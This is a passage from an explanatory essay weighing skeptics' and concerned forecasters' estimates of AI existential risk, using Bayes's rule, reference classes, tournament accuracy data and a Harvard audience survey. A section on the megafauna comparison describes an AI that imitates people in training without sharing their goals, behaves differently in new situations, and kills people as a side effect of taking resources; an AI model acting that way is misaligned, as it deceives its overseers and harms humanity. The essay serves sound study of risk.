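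The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes's rule, if an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% needs evidence with a ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 25% needs a ratio of only 3. But the maxim doesn't determine the starting probability. Catastrophe and survival are the only two possibilities, so calling one extraordinary is the same as calling the other nearly certain, and each side can use the maxim to demand proof from the other.

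The concerned participants' median estimate of 20% leaves an 80% chance that there will be no existential catastrophe by 2100, so most of them shouldn't have called survival extraordinary. They could call the skeptics' confidence extraordinary, since the median skeptic was 99.88% sure that there would be no such catastrophe. Only someone who expects disaster by default can say that survival itself needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares take that position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

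Forecasters often get a starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. A doctor who knows that 5% of earlier patients had complications after an operation can start from 5% for the next patient. AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class, and the two groups used different ones.

### Humanity's record of survival

The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people usually cope. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a number. If something hasn't happened in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at

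$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If our species is 300,000 years old, it has survived about 3,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century is about 0.03%. The median skeptic's 0.12% is slightly higher.

Humanity's survival through past centuries is good evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and other dangers that were present all along. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because none of those centuries had machines that could outperform people. The skeptics themselves gave a 90% chance that this century will have such machines. Counting our survival as a series of successful trials is also misleading, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be alive to record it.

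A better reference class might be dangerous new technologies, none of which has wiped us out, but the estimate then depends on how many we count. If we count ten, Laplace's rule gives the next one about an 8% chance of wiping us out, and if we count a hundred, it gives 1%. Neither count is obviously wrong, and both estimates are well above the skeptics' median.

Another possible class is failed predictions of disaster. One skeptic mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. The record of such predictions is a legitimate reason for doubt, and it doesn't have the problem of missing observers, because plenty of people would have survived a computer breakdown to report it. But programmers spent years repairing software before the deadline, so the danger may have been real and the warnings may have worked. Y2K still counts in the skeptics' favour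 if people will respond to warnings about AI as they did then, but it doesn't support the idea that the warnings are false.

The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. They thought reality is usually too complicated for such arguments, and that a catastrophe would require many separate things to go wrong. Someone can hold this view and still judge arguments without regard to their conclusions, as long as the skeptic is equally distrustful of long arguments that AI will end poverty or that humanity will survive. Some concerned participants argued, like Soares, that survival also requires many things to go right.

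A skeptic whose 0.1% already reflects this distrust would count the distrust twice by also marking down Carlsmith's argument for its length.

### The arrival of something more capable

The concerned group started from a different set of cases. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Humans mostly didn't hate these animals, but they wanted food and land and were better at getting them. The group argues that if AI becomes much more capable than people, people may fare no better.

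This class includes the feature that makes AI unusual, a large difference in ability, but it has serious weaknesses. The extinctions are not independent cases, because they all involved the same newcomer, *Homo sapiens*. They resemble the hundreds of mistaken judgments that the man in Rinard's example made about coin tosses, which all had the same source. Many species also survived our arrival, and some, such as rats, have thrived. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often humans have driven other species to extinction.

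The mammals also couldn't influence what humans were like, whereas people choose what to train an AI on, can test it and can sometimes switch it off. Several skeptics made points of this kind. One expected AI to absorb human values because it learns from human data. Blake asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every last cockroach. The concerned participants answered that an AI wouldn't have to hunt anyone. It might use up the Earth's resources for some other purpose and kill people as a side effect. They also argued that a system can imitate people well in training without sharing their goals, and then behave differently in new situations.

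These are arguments about premises, and a reader can weigh them without first deciding how likely extinction is. They also show that the comparison with mammals applies only once AI is far more capable than people. It gives no evidence about when that will happen, and the median skeptic didn't expect AI to become the dominant force until 2450.

### Using more than one reference class

A forecaster can weight each reference class by how well it seems to fit and take the average, rather than choosing only one. As one concerned participant pointed out, the existence of different reference classes should at least cast doubt on very confident starting points.

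Suppose a skeptic's usual reasons imply a risk of 0.1%, but the skeptic admits a 1% chance that the comparison with large mammals is right, in which case the risk is 20%. The average is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%, three times the original figure. With a 10% chance that the comparison is right, the average is about 2%. To stay at 0.1%, the skeptic must be almost certain that the comparison is worthless. The skeptics gave good reasons to doubt it, but those reasons don't seem strong enough to justify that much certainty.

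But averaging can be abused. Anyone can invent a frightening comparison and demand that others give it a weight of 10%. The class with the highest number has the most influence on an average, so worried people can raise the estimate with each frightening class they add. A class deserves weight only if it shares features that would cause the outcome. The mammals share one such feature and lack others, which seems enough to show that 0.1% is too low, but not that 20% is right.

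If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, and we treat each group's medians as one person's views, the skeptics' figures (0.12% for catastrophe and 90% for powerful AI) imply a risk of about one in 750 once such AI exists. The concerned group's figures imply a risk of nearly one in four. The groups disagree mostly about what happens after powerful AI is built, where experience offers the least help, and hardly at all about whether people will build it this century.

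### Whose forecasts of AI progress came true

Superforecasters have earned some trust by predicting events well, but mostly over short periods. In one large project that established their reputation, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

The tournament of 2022 now provides some evidence about AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that events had settled by 2025. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests or in a contest, and these are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

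| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the specialists had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios and get about 65 in favour of the specialists. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be, and a ratio of 3 or 4 is more realistic.

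The skeptics' assumption that things change slowly did better on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and this time the specialists were further off. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving trends. Predicting little change is therefore a good default, but it failed on AI.

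Forecasters also did better once they had seen how fast AI was improving. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. So the errors made in 2022 don't prove that forecasters will always underestimate AI.

### Why those errors bear only partly on extinction

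A reader who trusts the superforecasters and the specialists equally might average their estimates of the probability of AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, and get 1.7%. If the forecasts of AI progress lead the reader to trust the specialists three times as much as the superforecasters on extinction too, the weighted average rises to about 2.3%. Even complete trust in the specialists would raise it only to 3%.

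The reader probably shouldn't extend all of that trust to the long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how high they put the long-term risks. Many of those questions weren't about AI, so predicting AI well could still be connected to judging its dangers well, though there is no sign of that so far.

The main reason for caution is that a gold medal in mathematics is evidence about how soon AI will be very capable, but not much evidence about whether such an AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. The skeptics had already granted that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, so faster progress contradicts their views on timing more than their reasons for expecting humanity to survive.

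A later survey suggests how much the timing of AI progress matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If the same fivefold increase applied to existential catastrophe, the median skeptic who had expected slow progress and got rapid progress should raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%. The concerned group's median would still be more than 30 times higher.

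The skeptics were therefore right to give their priors some weight, but not as much as they did. Superforecasters have a record of resisting exciting stories, which is a reason to take their doubts seriously. But that record comes from short-term questions, and their expectation of slow change has already proved wrong for AI. Skeptics who relied heavily on that expectation should raise their estimates of extinction risk. Nothing in these results refutes the other argument for skepticism, that killing everyone would be difficult.

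### An evening at Harvard

Most people encounter this dispute in a much shorter form than an eight-week study. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

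The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was because people answered in broad ranges. The average rose by only about 6 points, to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. One was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

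The study had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their answers only because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

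Still, the pattern among newcomers and experts is roughly what we should expect from coherent people. An argument should change a person's estimate the first time they take it into account. People who had read a lot about AI risk had presumably heard most of Soares's case before, so hearing it again gave them little reason to change their estimates. The same is true of the skeptics in the institute's second project, who had already spent months on the subject in the tournament.

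The same argument can move people by different amounts depending on their starting probabilities, so the gap between the newcomers' 12-point shift and the skeptics' 0.02-point shift doesn't show that the newcomers were gullible or the skeptics stubborn. If the newcomers started near 50%, like the audience as a whole, a rise to 62% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and found the argument exactly as strong would end at 0.16%. On the Harvard survey, where the lowest answer was "under 5%", that skeptic would have given the same answer before and after.
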